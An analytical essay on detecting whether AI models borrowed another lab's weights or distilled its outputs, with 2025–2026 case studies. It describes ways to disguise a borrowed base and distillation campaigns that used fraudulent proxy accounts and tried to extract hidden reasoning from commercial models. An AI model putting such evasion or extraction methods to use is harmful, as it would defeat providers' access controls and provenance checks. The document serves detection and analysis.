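Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama's 7-billion-parameter version. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all 69. It still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model further trained on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original pretraining. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

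An accused lab might say that its model resembles another because both learned from the same web pages. To check whether shared data could cause a false positive, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no relationship at any of four checkpoints, up to 18 billion tokens. That is a short training run by current standards, but the p-values did not fall steadily as training went on.

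Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the embeddings, the table that gives each token its own list of n numbers. They calculate the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's. If one model descends from the other, the best rotation hardly moves anything. Otherwise, it looks random. They measure how near it is to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering, with a number c that reaches n for an exact copy. The p-value is then approximately

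ln p ≈ ln(n!) − c²/2

where n! allows for all the possible reorderings. They tried this on a small Qwen model with n = 896, after deleting its embeddings and training new ones with a different way of splitting text into tokens. For this n, c has to exceed about 102 before the result means anything. After 1.6 billion tokens of training c was only 94.5, so the test found nothing. By 12 billion tokens it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. So a new tokenizer is a poor disguise, because the rest of the network teaches the new embeddings its old arrangement.

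The method also distinguishes borrowed weights from a borrowed design. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Kimi K2, which they class as independently developed although Moonshot reused DeepSeek's architecture for it. They report that their test agreed with every known relationship in the set.

### Similarities that mean little

Some parts of unrelated models look alike. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with different starting weights had no significant match in their embeddings, but block-like patterns appeared in their attention layers. An analyst who looked only for visible patterns in the attention layers could mistake the effects of similar training for evidence of a shared base model.

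Normalisation weights are another trap. These numbers rescale the signal between layers, and developers usually start them all at 1. If they stay positive and near a common average m, with a spread of s around it, two unrelated sets have a cosine similarity of about

m² / (m² + s²)

If the spread is 10% of the average, two unrelated sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99, simply because both contain positive numbers of similar size. An analyst who expected unrelated weights to score zero would mistake this for near-proof of copying. Subtracting the average first removes most of this effect.

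A developer who wants to hide a borrowed base can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats the simple version of Zhu and colleagues' test. Their sturdier version uses the fact that each unit in these layers receives its input through two separate sets of weights, which must be in the same order for the network to work. It pairs up the two models' units once for each set and checks whether the pairings agree, which shuffling doesn't change. On 141 independent pairs of models, the scores were spread out much as chance would predict, while every related pair scored almost zero. The test still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

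Adding random noise is also a poor way to disguise a borrowed model. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings themselves to a small Qwen model, its score on a test of academic knowledge fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but they could still easily detect the original model.

Changing the number of layers is more effective against some tools. SOLAR-10.7B's developers stacked layers copied from Mistral-7B, increasing the number from 32 to 48, and then trained the model further. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match because it compares layers position by position. Zhang and Goldstein's method correctly identified the layers as Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24. A negative result from one tool may therefore be due only to how that tool lines up the layers.

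Bin Adil and Aamir aimed above all to avoid false accusations. In their main benchmark, their tool found the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, or higher, since many of the comparisons involved the same few models. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once considered robust.

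### Testing a model through its outputs

Even if a lab keeps its weights private, a borrowed base model can still be detected through the lab's API, though less reliably. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to the lab's model and the suspected base model, and count how often both answers start with the same token. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to" because almost any model would continue with "be".

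The count means little alone, because unrelated models often agree too. So the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that can't be its parents. They conclude that the suspect derives from the proposed parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose a suspect matches the proposed parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 350. The gap is nearly seven times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

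The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the truly derived models (its recall). Precision rose to nearly 100% when the researchers named the suspected parent in advance instead of searching through all the candidates.

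Using more prompts can make the test less precise. In the larger of the two benchmarks, doubling the prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 raised recall from 68% to 77% but lowered precision from 94% to 92%. With more data, the test detects fainter similarities, including some that have causes other than a shared base. The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in one benchmark and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialist models. If all the controls are general chatbots, any two medical models will look related, whether or not they share a base.

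The models that matter in disputes between leading labs are also far larger than the ones in this experiment. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 160 times the size of the largest model tested. Nikolić and colleagues expect heavy fine-tuning to weaken the test, and they didn't design it for developers who try to evade it.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested large commercial models, again using only single tokens of output, by comparing how often each model gives each possible answer. Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen3 model. The median distance between two samples known to come from the same model was 0.140, so the test couldn't tell Palmyra X5 from Qwen3. The result describes what one online service returned when queried. The researchers make no claim about intent and allow for innocent explanations.

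The same experiment shows that heavy post-training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia openly built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's, so an analyst who relied on this test would have named the wrong family.

Output tests can miss a borrowed base model or suggest one where there is none. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 in its outputs than two independently trained models did. Distillation can create a false match, because a student model learns to answer like its teacher but, as Bin Adil and Aamir note, inherits none of the teacher's weights. So a match in outputs may come from a borrowed base, a borrowed teacher or similar training data, and only the first involves inherited weights.

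Unusual knowledge is stronger evidence of a borrowed base model. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V turned out to have copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang and Goldstein, part of the evidence came from questions about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Few developers would have had training data on these, so a model that could read them probably got that ability from another model.

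### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a finished language model retains a faint record of the order of its training data, which is more distinctive than the model's style or knowledge. This happens because language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The paper's title, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, refers to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the old writing is still faintly visible.

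Developers normally shuffle their data before pretraining, so the resulting order shouldn't affect an unrelated model. The original developer can show the suspect model a sample of examples from the original training data, record the probability the model gives each one, and check whether examples from later in training get higher probabilities. If the trend is stronger than chance would explain, the suspect model must depend on that training run. Training separately on the same documents wouldn't produce this trend, because another lab would have shuffled them differently.

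The effect is tiny, with typical correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with a large enough sample. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tunes of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage was part of what hid their origin. The test also showed that Pythia's documentation appears to name the wrong version of the dataset for one of the models.

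A borrowed model is harder to detect when it can't be queried and only its published text is available. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens of that text. Another needed only a few hundred, but the base model's developer must first repeat the last part of pretraining several times with the data in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the second version mainly on models with 3 million parameters, with a small trial on models of up to 7 billion.

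Normally only the original developer knows the order of the training data, which is the main obstacle for outside analysts. Alibaba could use this method to check whether a rival had built on Qwen, but an independent analyst couldn't unless Alibaba released at least part of its training sequence. Labs are often reluctant to do that, partly because of copyright. The method is therefore best suited to a developer that already suspects someone of building on its model and is willing to show its evidence.

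### What a positive result is worth

Even an accurate test can mislead an analyst who had little reason to suspect borrowing beforehand. Suppose a test finds 85% of borrowed models and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones. A positive result is then 0.85 / 0.05 = 17 times as likely for a borrowed model as for an independent one, so it multiplies the odds of borrowing by 17.

| Probability of borrowing before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
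|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 14% |
| 10% | 65% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.2% |

If 10% of models are borrowed, 100 out of every 1,000 are. The test flags 85 of those and 45 of the 900 independent ones, so 85 of the 130 accusations, or 65%, are right. Someone who checks every new model against every possible parent is closer to the bottom row, where most accusations would be false.

This also affects how to read the precision that Nikolić and colleagues report. In their larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another model, so a positive result had a good chance of being right even if the test was uninformative. The same test would have lower precision in a group where most models were independent.

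*One Token Is Enough* reports an error rate of 7.3% at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal. At that rate, the paper's roughly 27,000 comparisons between different models would produce nearly 2,000 false matches. Palmyra X5 scored far inside the threshold, so it is a stronger case than the average positive. An analyst should therefore use the actual score where possible, not just whether the model passed or failed.

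This problem largely disappears when weight tests give p-values like 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, which outweigh any reasonable starting estimate. The remaining risk is that the analyst used the wrong files or that the test's assumptions don't hold, and each is far more likely than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

### Pangu Pro and Qwen

The best-known dispute over weight statistics began in July 2025, when a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured the standard deviation of the values in each of four attention weight matrices in every layer, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to the same mean and standard deviation, then calculated how closely Pangu's followed Qwen's.

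The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and training the result further. It also showed that another model, which Alibaba had openly upcycled, kept its parent's curves.

Huawei denied that it had made the model by further training another company's. Bin Adil and Aamir add that the group's online analysis was taken down and that no neutral party could repeat it while the press was covering the dispute.

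The statistics deserve some weight, since the accusers' method correctly classified 99.6% of pairs in a public benchmark when Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods. But the method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. Two curves with a few dozen points each can resemble each other because both models have similar patterns from early to late layers. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. If a similar training method can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is suspicious but not conclusive. Tests that match individual units or embeddings would be more convincing, since a shared method doesn't produce those matches.

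In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin".

An analyst estimating Huawei's skill may not need to settle whether Pangu Pro was built from Qwen's weights. According to Huawei's documentation, the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, not far below the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. If that is true, Huawei ran a very large training job even if it started with Qwen's weights. The accusation would then cast doubt on Huawei's honesty and on how much of the model's quality it could have produced alone, but not on its ability to run a training cluster. If Huawei borrowed the weights and also invented the token count, the model would be much weaker evidence of its abilities.

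### Training records in South Korea

A developer can answer an accusation of borrowing a base model better with training records than with more statistics. In January 2026 the South Korean government was judging a contest to develop a sovereign AI model, and entries had to be independent of foreign models. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, claimed that one entrant, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Z.ai. His evidence was that the two models had similar normalisation weights, but these can be very similar even in unrelated models.

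Upstage denied the claim and presented its training records, including logs and intermediate versions of the model. The accuser then apologised.

Records like these are persuasive because the start of a training run looks very different with borrowed weights. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its loss begins near ln(128,000), or about 11.8. A finished base model typically has a loss of around 2 or 3 on ordinary text, so a run that starts from one begins with a much lower loss. A lab could invent a graph of the loss, but inventing a series of intermediate models whose weights and performance fit the graph would be much harder. An outsider can also run a weight test on the earliest intermediate models, where an inherited base would be easiest to recognise.

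Another entrant, Naver, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen in its model. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the language model can process. Naver acknowledged the reuse, called it a technical choice, and said the core language model was its own. The government decided that the reuse broke the contest's independence requirement and eliminated Naver.

The two sides agreed on the main fact, so the judges had to decide what counts as independent. Their ruling is too coarse for estimating independent capability, because a company that pretrains its own language model and borrows an image component has shown much more skill than one that borrows everything, though both may fail the same rule. It would help more to know how long Naver would need to make a comparable encoder, and how much worse its model would be until then.

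### Rakuten AI 3.0 and Composer 2

People have identified other borrowed base models without statistics. When Rakuten published Rakuten AI 3.0, readers found DeepSeek V3 named in its configuration files, which tell software how to assemble and run a model. Rakuten's announcement had credited the open-source community without naming DeepSeek.

A configuration file is good evidence of a borrowed architecture but weaker evidence of borrowed weights, as Kimi K2 shows. The evidence that Rakuten borrowed weights is stronger because the company also referred to open-source work. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can compare them to check.

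Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor released in March 2026, had no public weights to test. A user noticed that the identifier Cursor's software used for the model included the name of Kimi K2.5, a model developed by Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from K2.5 and conceded that it should have said so at launch. Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorised commercial arrangement. The leaked name let outsiders identify the base model within days, but a more careful company could easily remove such evidence.

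Cursor also said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute that went into the final model, and that the rest came from its own training. Outsiders can't check this claim, but if it's true, Composer 2 is very different from a relabelled copy.

By the formula for training compute, pretraining Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2.5 builds on K2, so it took at least that much in total. If K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the compute behind Cursor's model, Cursor's own share was at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate for pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro. To use that much compute productively, a company must be able to obtain many chips, run them for long periods and create enough suitable training tasks.

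The figure also limits one error in the basic inference. An analyst who thought Cursor had made the whole model would divide its performance by three-quarters of the true compute, and so overestimate Cursor's efficiency by about a third. If 90% of the compute were borrowed, the same mistake would produce a tenfold overestimate.

Cursor's training of Composer 2 depended on the pretraining already done for Moonshot's K2.5, so Cursor's three-quarters share of the compute doesn't mean it could have produced three-quarters of the model's ability without Moonshot. In reinforcement learning, a model that never writes a working program earns no rewards to learn from. Without K2.5 or a similar base, Cursor's share of the compute might have achieved very little.

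The quarter also leaves out the work Moonshot did to learn how to build the base, including its failed experiments and data collection. By Cursor's figures, repeating only the final pretraining run would take a third as much compute as Cursor had already used, which suggests that it could get enough compute for one. But a company with less pretraining experience would probably need several attempts, and its base might still be worse than Moonshot's.

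Cursor depends less on Moonshot in particular than on open-weight models in general. It could apply the same training to a base model from DeepSeek or another lab, and nobody can take back weights it has already downloaded. Its independent capability, without access to other developers' models, depends on how good a base model it could pretrain itself, and Composer 2 gives almost no evidence about that.

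## Evidence that a model learned from another model's outputs

Weight tests can't detect distillation, so analysts have to use other evidence. The company that runs the teacher model keeps records of who sent it requests, and researchers can compare the two models' outputs. Officials or anonymous insiders also sometimes simply assert that a lab distilled another company's model.

Outsiders can check some of this evidence far more easily than the rest. Anyone can repeat a comparison of outputs while both models are available. Account records are harder to check because only the provider can read them, although other AI companies may have seen the same customers on their own platforms. When an official or insider makes a claim without giving reasons, outsiders can only check whether it fits the known dates and quantities.

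### Account records

Anthropic published the most detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought it from resellers with large networks of accounts.

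Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and metadata from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three labs had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

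Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary customer might do the same. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product roadmap, which is stronger evidence. Records like these can give a provider an early view of a hidden lab's work. In this case, Anthropic could see that MiniMax was interested in coding and using software tools.

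Account records show what a lab received, but not what it trained on. The lab might have thrown away most of the answers, or used them only to test its own model. Anthropic's count of the labs' requests could also be too high or too low. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic may have counted some of those customers' requests. But it would have missed requests from any accounts it never identified. Labs have also bought saved transcripts of other people's conversations with American models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and those purchases wouldn't appear in the records of a lab's own accounts.

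Some uses of Claude differ from ordinary distillation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way could gain a lot from Claude without training on Claude's sentences, so it might not write like Claude. Alibaba allegedly went further and used Claude to help develop its training software, reinforcement learning tasks and new architectures. An analyst making the basic inference would credit all that work to Alibaba's researchers.

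Alibaba also ran the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen 3.6 Plus was already popular in early April, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), so any Claude outputs used to train it must have come from earlier exchanges than the ones Anthropic counted.

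Anthropic competes with these labs, and its February announcement used the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Its rivals have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a campaign that sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. All three companies stand to gain from restrictions on Chinese labs, but it's unlikely that they all invented the activity.

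### How much text the labs collected

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, converted Anthropic's February counts into tokens so that he could compare them with an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. He left out DeepSeek, whose share was tiny, and assumed that each exchange with the other two labs contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

16.4 million exchanges × 10,000 to 25,000 tokens = 164 to 410 billion tokens

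He rounded this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he had helped build, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. He thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable, so the exchanges could have supplied all of it.

The table applies Lambert's assumption to each lab, and to Anthropic's later count for Alibaba.

| Lab | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
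|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 76 to 189 |

The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and it may be much higher than the number of new tokens Claude wrote. In agentic work, each request often repeats the conversation so far, including files and the results of earlier steps, and the estimate may include that text.

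Lambert thinks the total was large enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but he doubts that it was crucial. He expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect on V4, and suspects that a small team collected it without most of the company knowing. For the other labs, he points out that a teacher model's answers are difficult to use and that reinforcement learning is also needed. Their published research convinces him that they do reinforcement learning very well. He also expected Claude's value as a teacher to be temporary. Claude was unusually good at agentic work in February, but once several models were equally good, a lab could get similar examples elsewhere.

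This last argument is about dependence on Claude in particular. A lab that can easily replace Claude may still need some teacher.

Lambert also wrote before Anthropic published its figure for Alibaba, which is about nine times the February total for all three labs. Under the table's assumptions, Alibaba collected at least a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Lambert's doubts about quantity therefore apply well to DeepSeek but poorly to Alibaba, although his point about reinforcement learning applies to both.

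Lambert describes buying answers through an API as a way to get more compute when a lab can't get more chips. An analyst might try to correct for this by adding the teacher's computation to the lab's total, but the correction would be small. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If Claude had 100 billion active parameters, a number chosen only for illustration, 400 billion tokens would take

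2 × 100 billion × 400 billion = 8 × 10²² FLOP

or about 2.4% of V3's pretraining compute. The lab's main saving is that it doesn't have to develop a model capable of writing those answers, and a count of operations leaves that out.

### Similar answers and mistaken identities

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation from outputs alone. They looked for contradictions in a model's statements about its own identity and measured how similar different models' answers were at several levels of detail.

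Cheung reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that, for the identity measure, researchers used prompts designed to get past a model's training about who it is. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, made by Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it.

Most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, whether their weights were open or closed. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Cheung reports that Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus showed the highest or nearly the highest degrees of distillation.

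These scores can't separate deliberate distillation from the effects of shared web data. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and other assistants, including conversations in which the assistant names OpenAI as its maker. A lab that collects web pages for pretraining gets some of this text without sending OpenAI a request, and a model trained on it is likely to answer "OpenAI" when asked who made it. Shared web data can also lead two models to use the same phrases often and lay out answers the same way.

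Lee and colleagues also found that base models scored higher than models after post-training. Labs often distil during post-training, so if the measures detected only this, the scores should have risen. One explanation is that web data had already made the base models resemble other assistants, and post-training then taught each model its own name. But a lab can also deliberately put another model's answers into its pretraining data, so the result doesn't rule out intentional distillation.

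An identity slip is stronger evidence of distillation when the name is less common on the web. Suppose 20% of models that were not deliberately distilled can be tricked into naming OpenAI as their developer, compared with 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT. A slip then multiplies the odds of distillation by three. If the figures for Claude were 2% and 40%, a slip would multiply the odds by 20. These percentages are invented, but they show why Qwen-Max's answer looks more suspicious than DeepSeek-V3's. The absence of slips is only weak evidence against distillation, because a lab can easily delete other companies' names from its training data.

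Watermarks could provide stronger evidence. A provider can secretly divide the possible words at each point into two equal groups and make its model slightly favour one of them. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same bias. If 51% of 100,000 words from the student came from the favoured groups, instead of the expected 50%, the excess would be more than six standard errors.

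In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Cheung thinks the identity slips corroborate this, but a model giving the wrong name doesn't show that it carries a watermark. To check Bessent's claim, outsiders would need the results of a statistical test, and probably the provider's secret key to repeat it. They would also need to rule out the possibility that the lab had picked up watermarked text from the web.

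### The dispute over Kimi K3

In April 2026, White House official Kratsios wrote a memo accusing China of an industrial-scale campaign against American models that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes the memo. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios claimed more narrowly that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips.

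OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI could search its account records and had a strong reason to complain about any distillation, so his answer suggests that the company had not yet found clear evidence.

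Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts said the White House had not justified its claim. Some added that a model's output isn't copyrighted, which matters legally but has no bearing on whether K3 was trained on another model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a better objection, about timing. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

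K3's developer had more time to use Fable 5's answers than Xian's dates suggest. A blog entry by Willison (2026), dated 11 June, quotes an apology for hidden safeguards in Fable 5, so some users already had the model nearly five weeks before K3's launch. Fine-tuning can also be quick. DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3 would take less than two and a half hours on its 2,048 chips, and a hundred times as much would take about ten days. K3's developer could therefore have trained it on Fable 5's answers near the end of training.

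Moonshot almost certainly did most of the pretraining for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable was available, so Fable can't explain how Moonshot managed that pretraining. Older versions of Claude had been available for much longer, and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of distilling Claude. The dates fit a model that learned from several generations of Claude much better than one that depended mainly on Fable.

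Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. In August, researchers found that K3 reproduced some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning up to about a million times more readily than the next closest model, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. This similarity can't show whether K3 learned the passages directly from Claude and GPT, through another model or from public text.

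In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the accusation in a joint report, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies claimed that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data for K3, and GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In their view, distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement.

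The joint report may not be independent evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, according to Caixin Global. If the agencies relied mainly on those companies' records, the government has repeated the companies' evidence rather than confirmed it. The agencies' figure of billions of tokens since late 2024 is also too vague to support the word "core". A few billion tokens would be less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, while several hundred billion could matter a great deal.

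The agencies also concluded that DeepSeek's claim to have used very little compute for R1 was false, because it had used distilled data. Using distilled data doesn't show that the claim was false, because GPU-hours don't depend on where the training data came from. DeepSeek could have reported its chip use accurately even if R1 got some of its ability from another developer's model. China's commerce ministry rejected the whole report on 9 September, saying it lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

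Anthropic separately alleged that month that Moonshot had served Claude's answers in place of Kimi's and saved the exchanges for training. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. If this is true, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's online service at that time might have been testing Claude, and so could have misjudged even Moonshot's present capability. Running the published weights on independent hardware avoids this problem.

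OpenAI followed on 30 September with a report on attempts to extract hidden reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) says it offered no hard evidence for the link. The activity began at a low level on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users in total but wasn't sure they all belonged to one group. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

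Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot might have used OpenAI's models to help train K3, which it says came out on 16 July. But the requests OpenAI reported peaked more than a week later, and those made at the peak can't have contributed to K3 as launched. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the 16,000 exchanges would also contain only 0.4 billion tokens at most, or 2% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. OpenAI's report is therefore better evidence that people linked to Moonshot wanted the reasoning of OpenAI's models than that K3 had learned from it.

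In October the dispute shifted to newer models. The Information, a technology news outlet, cited people with direct knowledge who claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express, the models were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade launched on 17 October. The three companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

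IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the accusation. DeepSeek had credited its October improvement to reinforcement learning based on self-feedback. Both explanations could be partly right, since a lab can fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed without knowing how good the model was between them.

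### Distillation by American companies

China's commerce ministry made its own accusation on 27 July, claiming that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models in their research and training, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has disclosed that it fine-tuned Inkling partly on text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

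Fudan University accuses American critics of a double standard and gives Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of an American company distilling a Chinese model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5's weights, so "distilling" is the wrong word, but the example does show that American and Chinese developers depend on each other's models. Fudan's other examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, early models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on data derived from GPT models.

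Some large American companies also worry about treating distillation as theft. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called distillation essential and widespread. Caixin Global reports that the signatories wanted narrow legal and commercial rules against unlawful extraction instead of sweeping restrictions.

Analysts should ask the same questions of every lab. An analyst who discounts Moonshot's record for abilities learned from other developers' models, but doesn't do the same for Thinking Machines, will misjudge which lab is more skilled. The adjustment is probably smaller for frontier companies, which have less to learn from weaker models.

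### What happens when a lab loses its teacher

Changes in access can show how much a lab depends on another developer's model, even when we don't know exactly what the lab trained on. On 12 October, Anthropic announced one such change, a 90% to 99% cut in harvested data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai didn't immediately respond.

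If these labs depended heavily on Claude, their later models should fall further behind the frontier than they otherwise would have. An analyst could test this as follows:

1. Measure each lab's capability lag before the defences, using held-out tests.
2. Measure it again for models that the lab trained mainly on data collected afterwards.
3. Subtract the change in lag, over the same period, at similar labs that had not relied on Claude.

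Suppose the lag grows from five months to eight at labs that lost access to Claude, and from seven to eight at the others. The estimated effect of losing access is then 3 − 1 = 2 months. The subtraction removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a new shortage of chips or a pause in frontier releases.

Good comparison labs are hard to find. Anthropic has reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, and other labs may have trained on those labs' open-weight models. ByteDance is a candidate because Doubao scored low for distillation, but that score is uncertain, and ByteDance is a large company whose lag might change for other reasons.

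An analyst could also compare different skills within one lab, which keeps the staff and chips the same. MiniMax allegedly used Claude mainly for coding and tool use, so losing access to Claude should slow its progress in those areas more than in, say, translation. This comparison could miss part of the effect. Anthropic argues that a student model's reasoning also improves on many tasks its developer didn't target, in which case losing the teacher model would slow progress in translation too.

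The biggest complication is that a lab can switch to another teacher. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK claimed that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, a strong result from Kimi K3.1 Pro would show that Moonshot could manage without Claude, but Moonshot could still have relied on another American model. MiniMax redirected much of its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day, so a gap between teachers might be too short to affect a release.

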